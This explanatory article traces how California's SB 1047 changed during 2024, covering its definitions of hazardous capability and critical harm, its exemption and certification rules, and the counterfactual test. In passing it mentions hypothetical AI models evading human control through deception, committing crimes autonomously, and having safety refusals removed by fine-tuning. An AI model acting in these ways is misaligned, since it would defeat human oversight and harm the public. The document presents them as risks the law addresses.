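# How California's SB 1047 Moved from "Hazardous Capability" to "Critical Harm" in 2024

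## What SB 1047 was and how its text changed during 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act. In March, "Systems" became "Models" in the title. "Frontier" models are the most powerful of their day. The legislature passed the bill in August, but it never became law.

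Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between its introduction and passage. The early texts described the danger as a "hazardous capability" of the model. From June 20, the central term was "critical harm", a disaster that the model causes or enables. The bill required a developer (the company that trains the model) to test for the danger and sign a statement about it, so the definition helped determine what the tests had to look for. Other edits, some also made on June 20, changed the tests and the statement.

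### Purpose, backers, coverage and enforcement

The legislature justified the bill in its opening findings, stating that without proper human control, future AI might help people make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or tools for cyberattack. These findings appear in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the final text. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, similarly described the bill as intended to set guardrails against the "more catastrophic possibilities" that experts had raised.

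Most of the bill's duties fell on developers. They had to protect the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down, follow a written safety and security protocol (a plan for testing the model and managing its risks), report safety incidents within 72 hours, and report to the state in writing on how they met these duties. Until June, a developer could avoid most of these duties by certifying that its model lacked the dangerous capabilities. Smaller parts of the bill covered companies that rent out large computing clusters, employees who report violations, and a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute.

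In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that backs it. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as Wiener's coauthors. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. By the April hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee counted several technology companies and labor organizations in support. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, as did a coalition of industry associations.

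The bill applied only to very large models. In the March 20 text, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), or one that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. By June 5, the bill had dropped the benchmark test and required that the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as reasonably estimated by the developer. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would cost exactly $100 million. If that price halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost threshold, so cheaper computing would have raised the effective threshold instead of bringing smaller developers under the bill.

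From June 20 the bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From August 19 the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. A state body could change the operation thresholds from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would adjust only for inflation.

The state Attorney General would have enforced the bill through civil suits. Until August, the bill would also have created an office called the Frontier Model Division to receive developers' certificates, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The June 20 amendments moved the proposed division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a Board of Frontier Models. The August 19 amendments removed the division from the bill, kept the board and required developers to report directly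 to the Attorney General.

Penalties could reach 10 percent of a model's cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. Early versions of the bill counted all development costs except labor, but from June 5 it counted only the cost of the computing used in training. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million. In the final text, these penalties applied only if a violation had injured someone, damaged or taken property, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

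### Capability, harm and risk

The bill's definitions rest on a distinction between capability, harm and risk, which a delivery van can illustrate. If the van can reach 100 miles an hour, that top speed is a capability, whether or not anybody ever drives it that fast. If the van hits a cyclist, the injury is a harm. The risk is how likely such an injury is and how bad it would be, which depends on the driver, the road and the brakes as much as on the engine.

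A legislature could attach a duty to any of these. For example, a requirement that no van be able to exceed 60 miles an hour is a duty about capability. An inspector can check it on a test track before anyone sells the van, without knowing anything about the buyer. But the rule also prohibits a fast van whose owner never takes it out of a parking lot.

Suppose instead that the owner must compensate the cyclist. The harm triggers this duty, so nobody has to predict anything, but the duty begins only after the injury, and a court may have to decide whether the van caused it. California already had a general rule of this type. The Senate Judiciary Committee cites the state's Civil Code, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

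A duty to maintain the brakes and keep drunk drivers out of the cab is based on risk, so it applies before anyone gets hurt. Unlike a pure speed limit on the engine, it also takes precautions into account, but people can disagree about how much precaution is enough.

SB 1047 combined these approaches from the start. Under the March 20 text, a developer could not release a model while an "unreasonable risk" remained that somebody could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The amendments changed which of the three ideas (risk, capability or harm) was the defining one, and what a developer had to show about it.

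### How a California bill is amended and how to read a print

A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house, then in the other. Committee staff publish an analysis before each hearing, and the bill's author may agree to changes then. These changes can be small. According to a footnote in the April 2 analysis, Wiener agreed to remove the words "in 2024" from the definition of a covered model, where earlier amendments had left them by mistake.

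After a house adopts amendments, the legislature reprints the whole bill under a new date, which can be days after the decision to amend. A reader who matches an analysis to a text by date alone can therefore easily pick the wrong text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, lists the June 5 text in its heading "as proposed to be amended", and the next print is dated June 20. A committee voted on July 2 to pass the bill with amendments (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024), and the amended print is dated July 3.

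After the second house passes its version, the first house votes on whether to accept the changes. The "enrolled" text is the final version both houses have passed, ready for the governor.

Each amended print marks only its changes from the print immediately before it, with deleted words struck through and added words in italics. Some online copies lose this formatting. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a California news organization's page that collects all twelve texts, runs the old and new words together. Its April 16 text, for example, contains "require authorize a developer". The earlier text required a developer to determine whether its model qualified as safe, and the amendment made this optional by replacing "require" with "authorize".

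Struck-out words sometimes remain elsewhere in the bill. The June 5 print deletes a rule that operators of computing clusters must record their customers' internet addresses, but drafters had only moved it, and nearly the same rule is added a few lines further down. Because a print marks both deletions and additions, a reader can also recover the previous version from it by restoring the deletions and leaving out the additions.

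### The twelve texts

The dates in the table come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and LegiPlex shows which house made each amendment. The last column covers only the definition of the danger and the certificate, the signed statement about the model or about compliance that a developer had to file.

| Date (2024) | Stage | Main change to the danger definition or the certificate |
|---|---|---|
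| February 7 | Introduced in Senate | Starting point: "hazardous capability", and a certified "positive safety determination" for a model without one |
| March 20 | Amended in Senate | None |
| April 8 | Amended in Senate | None |
| April 16 | Amended in Senate | The determination becomes optional and takes the name "limited duty exemption" |
| April 30 | Amended in Senate | None |
| May 16 | Amended in Senate | None |
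| June 5 | Amended in Assembly | "Reasonable assurance" replaces the duty to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability; narrower wording for crimes by autonomous models |
| June 20 | Amended in Assembly | "Critical harm" receives a full definition; "hazardous capability" loses its definition and the exemption disappears |
| July 3 | Amended in Assembly | New wording for the cyberattack and autonomous-conduct harms; an audit report replaces an accredited auditor's certificate in the annual filing from 2028 |
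| August 19 | Amended in Assembly | "Materially enabled" replaces "enabled"; a statement of compliance replaces the certificate under penalty of perjury |
| August 22 | Amended in Assembly | None; the marked changes concern the members of the state board |
| September 3 | Enrolled | None |

Accounts of the bill often skip the April 30 and May 16 prints, which date from its passage through the Senate's committees. A committee voted on April 23 to advance the bill, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and on May 6 the Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, where it holds bills that would cost the state money until it decides on them. The committee scheduled its next hearing for May 16, the date of the second print.

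The bill's definition of "hazardous capability" changed at most in phrasing between March 20 and May 16. Every print opens with a digest, a summary by the legislature's lawyers, and the digests of April 16, April 30 and May 16 describe the exemption and the annual certificate in the same terms. This is weak evidence, because the digests mention a hazardous capability only "as defined" and might not show an edit inside the definition. The marked-up June 5 print supplies most of the missing evidence. Removing its additions recovers the May 16 definition, which matches the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March 20 text. Both include the same four kinds of harm, the same $500 million thresholds, and the same condition that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

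All the substantive changes to the danger definition therefore came in the Assembly, between June 5 and August 19. The Senate first passed the bill, by 32 votes to 1, when its text still covered hazardous capabilities. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dates that vote to May 21, a month before "critical harm" became the central term.

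The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9 on August 29, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

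## The February text: danger as a capability of the model

In the February text of SB 1047, how much a developer had to do depended on the definition of "hazardous capability." A developer that could not rule out such a capability could still train and release its model, but only with a long list of safeguards.

### What counted as a hazardous capability

The introduced text defined the term as the capability of a covered model "to be used to enable" a listed harm. The capability counted only if the harm was "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The list had four entries:

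1. Someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties result.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure do at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or in several related ones.
3. An AI model acting autonomously does at least $500 million of damage through conduct that would violate California's Penal Code if a human did it.
4. Some other threat to public safety and security is about as severe as the first three.

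The definition has exactly the same wording in LegiPlex's copy of the April 8 print.

The words "to be used to enable" covered a model that could help cause a harm, even if nobody had attempted that harm and the model could not carry it out alone. A model that could supply one missing step in a weapon design might qualify. The bill never defined "enable", so it left open how large the model's contribution had to be. The phrase also fits the third harm badly, because nobody is using a model that commits crimes autonomously.

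The harms had to be very large. The weapons entry had no dollar figure, but it required mass casualties, a term the bill also left undefined. A plot that produced a working nerve agent but killed nobody would not have met it. For cyberattacks, damage from related incidents was added together, so fifty linked attacks on hospitals at $10 million each would have reached the $500 million threshold. The attacks also had to be on critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. That definition probably excluded a film studio, for example.

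The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the bill but wanted the $500 million thresholds removed. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, it called the figure "remarkably high" and argued that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It also wanted the weapons provision, which counted only casualties, to include property damage.

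The institute was right about the testing problem. A tester can find out whether a model spots a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, but the cost of a blackout caused by exploiting that flaw depends on how long the power stays off, who loses it and how fast engineers respond. None of these is a property of the model. The February text treated the danger as a capability of the model, but the tester still had to start from a disaster of a certain size and work backward to what the model could contribute.

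### The counterfactual test

The second half of the definition was a counterfactual test that compared an attacker who has a covered model with the same attacker without one. If a chatbot repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, the capability does not count, because the attacker could have read the page in a library and the chatbot has made the attack hardly any easier.

In February, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the definitions in the introduced bill one by one in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post worried that "hazardous" might include all the dangerous information already in California's public libraries, but then quoted the definition to answer that worry.

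Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available resources. The bill did not use this term and set no numerical threshold for "significantly". In a hypothetical trial, 10 of 100 novice teams complete a laboratory step with the internet alone, and 15 of 100 complete it with both the internet and the model. The success rate rises by half, but most teams still fail. Two honest developers could disagree about whether that increase is significant, and the bill's text would not have settled the question.

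Because the text said "a covered model", the baseline was a world without any covered models, rather than one missing only the developer's own. If two companies each released a covered model that gave equally good help with a pathogen, neither could have argued in its defense that the other's model already provided that help. Smaller models stayed in the baseline. If a capable free model below the size threshold already helped attackers, a developer could have argued that its own, larger model added little. The June 20 text removed this test.

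### Capabilities that appear only after modification

Under the second paragraph of the definition, a capability counted even if it appeared only after fine-tuning and other changes by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities".

The bill defined a post-training modification broadly, to include further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and the combination of the model with other software. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents. If an outside expert can remove the refusals with some extra training and the model then gives useful answers, it has the hazardous capability under the bill's definition, despite the original refusals. The refusals could still matter later, as one of the safeguards the developer relied on to release the model.

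This clause made sense for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot stop a stranger from doing what the expert did. But it was weak because it set no limit on the expert's effort. An expert with a large budget and a specialized dataset could train a model to do things it couldn't do before, and the new capability would come more from the dataset than from the original model. The counterfactual test only partly addressed this problem, because it compared the attacker's position with and without a covered model and ignored how much work had gone into modifying the model.

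### The comparison with President Biden's executive order

A federal definition already existed when Wiener introduced the bill. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to act on AI and required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The two definitions cover similar ground:

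| Element | Executive order, October 2023 | SB 1047, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Core idea | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety | Capability to be used to enable one of four harms |
| Weapons | Makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use weapons of the same four types | Mass casualties from such a weapon |
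| Cyberattack | Powerful attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws | $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure |
| Autonomy | Evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation | $500 million of damage by autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human |
| Modified models | Includes a model that someone could "easily" modify to perform this way | Includes what third-party experts can bring out, with no requirement that it be easy |
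| Safeguards | Do not take a model out of the definition | Their removal is one of the modifications to consider |

The order described tasks, so a tester could check its weapons example fairly directly by giving novices a task with and without the model. Under the bill, which described disasters, the tester also had to judge whether success at the task could lead to mass casualties. The order's comparison with what non-experts could otherwise do resembles the bill's counterfactual test, but it appeared only in the weapons example. The bill applied its test to all four harms and did not restrict it to non-experts.

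There is good evidence that the drafters borrowed from the order, but most of it concerns other definitions. Both documents used 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" as a threshold, and the Senate Judiciary Committee stated that the bill took the same threshold as the order's reporting requirements. The definitions of a computing cluster match even more closely, since both refer to machines "transitively connected" by a network of over 100 gigabits with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Two drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. The February definition of an AI model also repeats much of a federal statute's definition of AI, which the order also cited.

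The case that "hazardous capability" itself was borrowed from the order is weaker. Weapons, cyberattack and autonomy appear in the same sequence in both lists, but people who worried about advanced AI in 2023 commonly named all three. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, conceded that it seemed in line with the order's goals "in some respects" but complained that the assessment of a "hazardous capability" was a novel concept. Wiener's plans for a bill also predate the order. He proposed an "intent bill" on AI safety, SB 294, in September 2023, according to the Wikipedia article on SB 1047. He could still have borrowed from the order by rewriting the definition after October.

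The duties attached to the two definitions also differed. The order required developers to report on their training plans, security and test results, but did not require them to certify that a model lacked a dangerous capability.

### The positive safety determination

That certificate was central to the California bill. It recorded a "positive safety determination", meaning the developer had found that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability in its model. A developer had up to two chances to make this determination, one before training and one after.

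Before training a covered model, the developer had to determine whether it could make the finding, unless the model was a derivative, meaning a copy or modified version of another model. The developer had to take account of all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices, applicable safety standards, and guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and the proposed Frontier Model Division. The industry coalition objected that nobody yet knew what would qualify as a best practice. Wiener answered that he had left the term open on purpose because the field would change.

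The developer also had to rule out the possibility that the model "may come close" to having a hazardous capability, after allowing for a reasonable margin for safety and for post-training modifications. A model could therefore fail the standard without having a hazardous capability.

To see how these conditions would have combined, suppose evaluators could score a model's usefulness for building a weapon from 0 to 100, with the capability becoming hazardous at 60. A developer that chose a safety margin of 15 points would have to keep its model below 45. If the model scored 35 in testing but expert fine-tuning might add 12 points, the developer would have to plan for a score of 47. The model would fail, even though the modified version would still be 13 points below the hazardous level. No such scale existed, and the bill did not say how large a reasonable margin was.

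A developer could also make the determination by comparison, if its model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than one of two kinds of model: a model too small for the bill to cover that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or another model that already had a positive determination. The first comparison would rarely have helped, since few companies use more than 10^26 operations to train a model that performs worse than a smaller one. The second could have cleared a series of models, each weaker than one already cleared.

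But those benchmarks measured general performance, so a model could score lower on all of them and still be better at virology because of its training data. By April 8 the bill also required that the new model not have "greater general capability" than the reference model. This covered models whose overall ability the benchmarks understated, but not models that were better only in a narrow field. An error in the first determination could also have carried over to every model that relied on it.

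A developer that made the finding had to send the Frontier Model Division a certificate giving the basis for it, under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model under the safeguards described below. After training, it had to test the model's capabilities according to its own safety and security protocol and try again to make the finding.

A developer whose model passed this second stage had to submit another certificate, this time with the testing method and results, within 90 days and no later than 30 days after release. This provision did not mention perjury, and the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that Wiener make the two procedures consistent.

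### What happened when a determination was wrong

The February text had no special protection for honest mistakes, but the bill contained one by March 20. A developer that made a "good faith error" in its determination still counted as compliant if it reported the error to the division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. In the April 8 print, this protection applied only to the subdivision on determinations before training and would not have helped a developer that discovered its error a year after release.

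Under another rule, in the bill from the start, a certificate did not relieve a developer of its duties if the determination behind it was unreasonable. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its tests.

The bill gave "reasonably foreseeable" an unusual meaning. A risk qualified if any other developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. It also qualified if the US AI Safety Institute (a federal testing body), the Frontier Model Division, or a standards or testing organization cited by either of those two bodies had done so. The text did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so on a literal reading a company could have acted unreasonably by missing a danger that a rival had found and kept secret. Because the test counted risks identified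 at any point before release, a discovery made during training could undermine a determination that had looked sound when the developer signed it.

### Duties without a determination

A developer that could not make the determination took on duties at every stage of the model's life.

**Before training**, it had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers;
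- be able to shut down all the copies in its possession or control;
- implement all covered guidance;
- write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it each year and send a copy to the division;
- refrain from training at all if an "unreasonable risk" remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

**After training**, it had to carry out the capability tests.

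**Before release**, it had to:

- put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from causing a critical harm with the model or with a derivative of it;
- make it possible, as far as reasonable, to trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to the model and the responsible user;
- set reasonable requirements for developers who built on the model;
- refrain from release if an unreasonable risk remained that a person could use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

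Each year, the developer had to file a certificate of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to describe the nature and size of the model's hazardous capabilities, the test results, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent harm.

The developer's protocol had to include specific tests and the results that would be good enough to exclude a hazardous capability. The developer also had to explain how the tests allowed for expert modification and for the margin of safety, and to give enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prescribed no test, so the developer chose both the tests and the passing results, subject to the division's guidance.

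Mowshowitz pointed out that the shutdown duty reached only copies within the developer's possession or control, so it would not apply to copies outside that control, where a shutdown mattered most. The prohibition on training covered harm by "the covered model itself", while the prohibition on release mentioned only a person who uses the model, although autonomous crime was on the list of harms.

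A developer that made a positive determination still had to reevaluate its safeguards periodically and report safety incidents. At first, incidents included the theft of any covered model. By April 8, theft and failures of control counted as incidents only for models without a positive determination.

### Where "critical harm" already appeared

"Critical harm" had its own entry among the February definitions, but the entry only pointed to the four harms listed under "hazardous capability". The term was used mainly in the duties described above. It appeared in seven clauses of the section on developers, all addressed to developers without a positive determination. Whether a developer had these duties depended on the definition of "hazardous capability", and the developer's precautions had to prevent critical harms.

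The protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that, if it did, its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. A developer could therefore build a very dangerous model and still comply, as long as its safeguards were good enough.

In four of the seven clauses, a critical harm mattered only if it resulted from a hazardous capability, so the counterfactual test applied through that term. The other three mentioned critical harm alone. One of them required safeguards against a person using the model to create a derivative that then caused a critical harm. Read literally, that clause applied even if the harm would have been just as easy to cause without a covered model. A developer could argue that the test still applied because it introduced the list of harms. The drafting allowed both readings.

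### The objection that nobody can prove a capability absent

Critics attacked the determination within days. In a post on February 9, 2024, Chris Lengerich objected that the bill required developers to assess the "long-term impact" of their models. This overstates the text, which concerned what a model could do, not its eventual effect on society. But the definition of post-training modification included tools and software that other people might add later, so developers did have to consider additions they could not predict.

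*California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued more precisely that the bill applied the precautionary principle before training and not only before distribution. That principle treats a thing as dangerous until someone shows it to be safe. The industry coalition went furthest and called the determination impossible, partly because of a supposed "catch-22" between testing and training. The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harms by third parties.

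These complaints have a real basis, because it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability. One successful demonstration proves that a model has it, but a failed one proves much less, since a better prompt, another tool or a week of fine-tuning might have succeeded. The February text gave developers even more to test by counting what experts could bring out and by ending its list of harms with a catch-all for comparable threats, and no finite set of tests can cover all of these possibilities.

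The most direct reply came from the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, not the bill's sponsors. They pointed out that the bill required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make a positive determination that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. On their reading, a developer that could not do so had not violated the bill and could still train the model under the safeguards. The staff expected this to be the normal case before training, given how powerful the models were likely to be.

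Wiener and the sponsors used the same uncertainty as an argument for the bill. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. He wrote that these models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, and that without testing nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had warned that it was "no longer obvious" that systems beyond GPT-4 could not cause catastrophic harm.

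These replies address the claim that the bill made training impossible. The word "reasonably" also meant that the bill did not demand proof. The replies do less to address the complaint about cost. If hardly anyone could make the determination needed for an exemption, nearly every developer of a covered model would have had the full set of duties. Whether that was acceptable depended on one's view of the duties. Supporters saw them as precautions that leading companies already took, while opponents saw them as an open-ended burden based on undefined terms.

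The perjury clause made an individual answerable for the finding. Critics later claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that this was unlikely because a perjury conviction in California requires a person to willfully state something they know to be false. Wiener likewise told two of the bill's loudest opponents, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that good-faith mistakes are not perjury. Even with honest mistakes protected, the finding was no easier to make, and a cautious officer might still have refused to sign.

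The committee staff accepted part of the criticism. They called the language "arguably overly vague", noted how many of the bill's standards depended on the word "reasonable", and recorded Wiener's promise to keep working on it. The committee approved the bill with amendments on April 2 by a vote of 9–0, according to LegiScan. The April 16 version of the bill made the determination optional.

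## The April to June 5 texts: an exemption for models without a hazardous capability

The April 16 amendments still exempted models without a hazardous capability from most of the bill's duties, as the February version had, but developers no longer had to investigate before training whether a model qualified. The amendments replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption", defined in almost the same words. Each applied if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. On June 5 the Assembly lowered that standard and narrowed the definition of a hazardous capability.

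### From "shall determine" to "may determine"

The earlier texts required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a positive safety determination. The April 16 text changed "shall determine" to "may determine," making it optional for a developer to determine whether its model qualified for the exemption.

Before April 16, a developer that planned from the start to adopt every safeguard in the bill still had to work through the official guidance and decide whether it could make the finding. Skipping that step violated the bill, however good the developer's safeguards were. After April 16, the developer could go straight to the safeguards.

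It still owed all of them, because they applied to any covered model until that model had an exemption. The choice also lasted only until training ended. At that point a developer without an exemption "shall perform capability testing" to find out whether its model qualified. A developer could therefore decline to predict what its model would be able to do, but it still had to measure it. (In the April 16 print, this clause still refers to a "positive safety determination", a term that the same print removes from the definitions.)

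Ten industry associations that opposed the bill, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, called the new exemption "a distinction without a difference" in a letter of May 8. They pointed out that the new definition mirrored the old one and that a developer without an exemption had the same duties as a developer that could not make the old determination. The letter appears in *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), from the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), one of the ten.

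They were mostly right, since the amendment removed one required analysis and left the safeguards in place. But the same letter opens by describing the bill as a requirement "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training". Even the February text did not require that, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had already pointed out.

Some of the other April 16 edits made a practical difference to developers. Senator Wiener listed several of them at a hearing on April 23, which is transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), and explained that they followed from his discussion with the chair of the Judiciary Committee:

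- **Guidance.** A developer seeking an exemption had to take account of all "covered guidance". The amendment dropped the standards of standard-setting organizations from that term, along with practices that academic and nonprofit experts recognized. Federal and state guidance and industry best practices remained.
- **Honest mistakes.** A good-faith error that the developer reported on time no longer counted as an unreasonable exemption. Previously the bill protected such errors in one place without mentioning them in its rule on unreasonable determinations.
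- **State help.** The proposed Frontier Model Division had to publish thresholds and benchmarks for the exemption by July 1, 2026.

Another edit required testing plans from developers without an exemption to address the possibility that someone could use the model to modify itself or build another covered model in a way that produced hazardous capabilities.

### From excluding a possibility to giving reasonable assurance

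*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an analysis by the bill-tracking firm MultiState, describes the June 5 amendments as a response to concerns from industry groups. One concern, raised in the May 8 letter, was that developers had to certify their finding under penalty of perjury when the certainty it required was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain".

The June 5 print required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability, replacing the earlier requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had one.

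Suppose a developer's experts run every test they can think of, find nothing, and estimate a 3 percent chance that they have missed a hazardous capability. Under the old wording, the developer would have had to argue that it could reasonably disregard that possibility, whereas under the new wording it would have had to argue that 97 percent confidence was enough. A court might have reached the same result in both cases because of the word "reasonably", but the new wording made it easier for a cautious officer to sign.

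The amendment made a similar change to the second half of the test. Previously, the developer had to exclude the possibility that the model "may come close" to having a hazardous capability, which, read strictly, meant excluding even a chance that it might come close. Under the June 5 text, the developer needed reasonable assurance that the model "will not come close". The "or" between the two halves also became "and", but only because the sentence was now negative. Both versions required the developer to rule out both conditions.

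The bill then defined its new standard: "Reasonable assurance does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." This limited how much certainty the state could demand but set no minimum for developers to meet. A developer could cite the definition if the Attorney General demanded proof, but could not tell from it whether 70 percent confidence, for example, was enough.

Since February, the bill had required a developer's safety and security protocol to give "reasonable assurance" about the results of following it, and the amendment applied the same standard to the exemption. The change also brought the text closer to how Wiener had described the bill. At the April hearing he told senators, "We're not asking for perfection", and added that nobody can reduce risk to zero.

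The amendment changed only how sure the developer had to be that its model lacked a hazardous capability. The developer still had to test for the same things and leave a margin for safety.

By June 5 the bill had also relaxed its standard for developers that had no exemption and relied on safeguards. In April, their protocols had to give assurance that the safeguards would "prevent critical harms". Under the June 5 text, the safeguards had to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms, so a protocol could meet the standard even if a small risk remained.

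The June 5 amendments also limited a developer's responsibility for other people's versions of its model. If somebody fine-tuned a model using more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original, the result no longer counted as a derivative, so the original developer's duties to prevent harm through derivatives did not cover it. For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25. The bill did not specify whether the same limit applied to modifications by outside experts, which the developer had to consider when it sought an exemption.

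### A new baseline for the counterfactual test

A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. The June 5 text narrowed this to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", so the comparison was now with an attacker who could still use exempt models.

Suppose that 10 of 100 novice teams can complete a dangerous laboratory step without any covered model, 20 can with the exempt covered models already on the market, and 22 can with a new model. The old wording compared the new model with having no covered model at all, so the new model appeared to help 12 additional teams, even though exempt models already provided enough help for 10 of those teams. The new wording assumed that an attacker could still use the exempt models, so the new model was responsible for only two more successes.

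The baseline still excluded dangerous models. Suppose 60 teams succeed with a rival's model that does not qualify for an exemption, and 62 succeed with the new one. The baseline is still 20 teams, so the new model counts as helping 42, and its developer cannot defend it by pointing to the rival. The old text probably led to the same result, but a developer could have argued that "a covered model" meant only its own. On that reading, each of two equally dangerous models would have seemed to add little, because the other was in its baseline. The June 5 wording ruled out that reading.

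MultiState summarized the edit as clarifying that the definition of hazardous capability does not apply to models with an exemption. This misreads the edit, because the added words describe the models missing from the comparison and do not take any model out of testing.

The new baseline had its own weakness, because it could rise over time. Suppose a model is hazardous if it helps 20 more teams succeed, and developers leave a margin by claiming an exemption only for models that help fewer than 15 more. The first model raises the number of successful teams from 10 to 20, the second raises it to 30, and the third raises it to 40. All three qualify, because each adds only 10 teams to a baseline that includes the earlier models. Yet with the third model, 30 more teams succeed than would in a world without covered models, well past the hazardous level. Under the old baseline, even the second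 model would not have qualified.

The edit also made two definitions circular. A model qualified for the exemption if it had no hazardous capability, but whether it had one depended on a comparison with a baseline that included the models that qualified. Read literally, those included the model being tested. If it qualified, it stayed in the baseline, so it made no difference to the comparison and had no hazardous capability. If it did not qualify, it left the baseline and might have one. Either answer could therefore be consistent with the definitions. A court would presumably have avoided this problem by leaving the tested model out of the baseline.

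### Narrower harms

The third harm on the list had been $500 million of damage by an AI model whose autonomous conduct would violate California's Penal Code "if undertaken by a human". The June 5 text specified a human "with the necessary mental state" and also required the conduct to cause bodily harm to a person or the theft of, or harm to, property.

Most crimes depend on a person's state of mind. Moving money out of another person's account, for example, is theft if done on purpose but not if done by mistake. The earlier wording did not specify what state of mind to assume when imagining a person in the AI model's place. Under the June 5 wording, courts would assume the guilty one, so an unauthorized transfer by a model would count as theft without any inquiry into the model's intentions.

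This part of the edit therefore mainly clarified the definition, while the new requirement about results narrowed it. For example, secretly recording a confidential phone call can be a crime in California. If an AI model did this on a huge scale and the leaks ruined several business deals, the losses might exceed $500 million without any injury, theft or damaged property. The earlier text would have covered that case, but the June 5 text probably would not.

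By June 5 the last item on the list had also changed, from "other threats" of comparable severity to "other grave threats". The requirement of comparable severity already excluded minor threats, so adding "grave" probably made little difference. The dollar thresholds would rise with inflation from 2026.

### The certificates under the June 5 text

A developer could owe the Frontier Model Division up to three kinds of certificate, depending on whether and when its model became exempt.

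| Certificate | Who had to file it | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption before training | A developer that decided its model qualified before training it | The basis for that decision | On making the decision, with no fixed number of days |
| Results after training | A developer that finished training without an exemption | A statement of compliance, the basis for deciding whether the model qualified, and the test methods and results | Within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after release |
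| Annual compliance | A developer whose model had no exemption | A statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, the test results, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent harm | Each year, on a date chosen by the division |

A developer that claimed an exemption before training filed only the first certificate. If a model first qualified for one after training, the developer filed the second certificate, and its duty to file annually ended. If the model never qualified, the developer filed the second certificate and then one each year.

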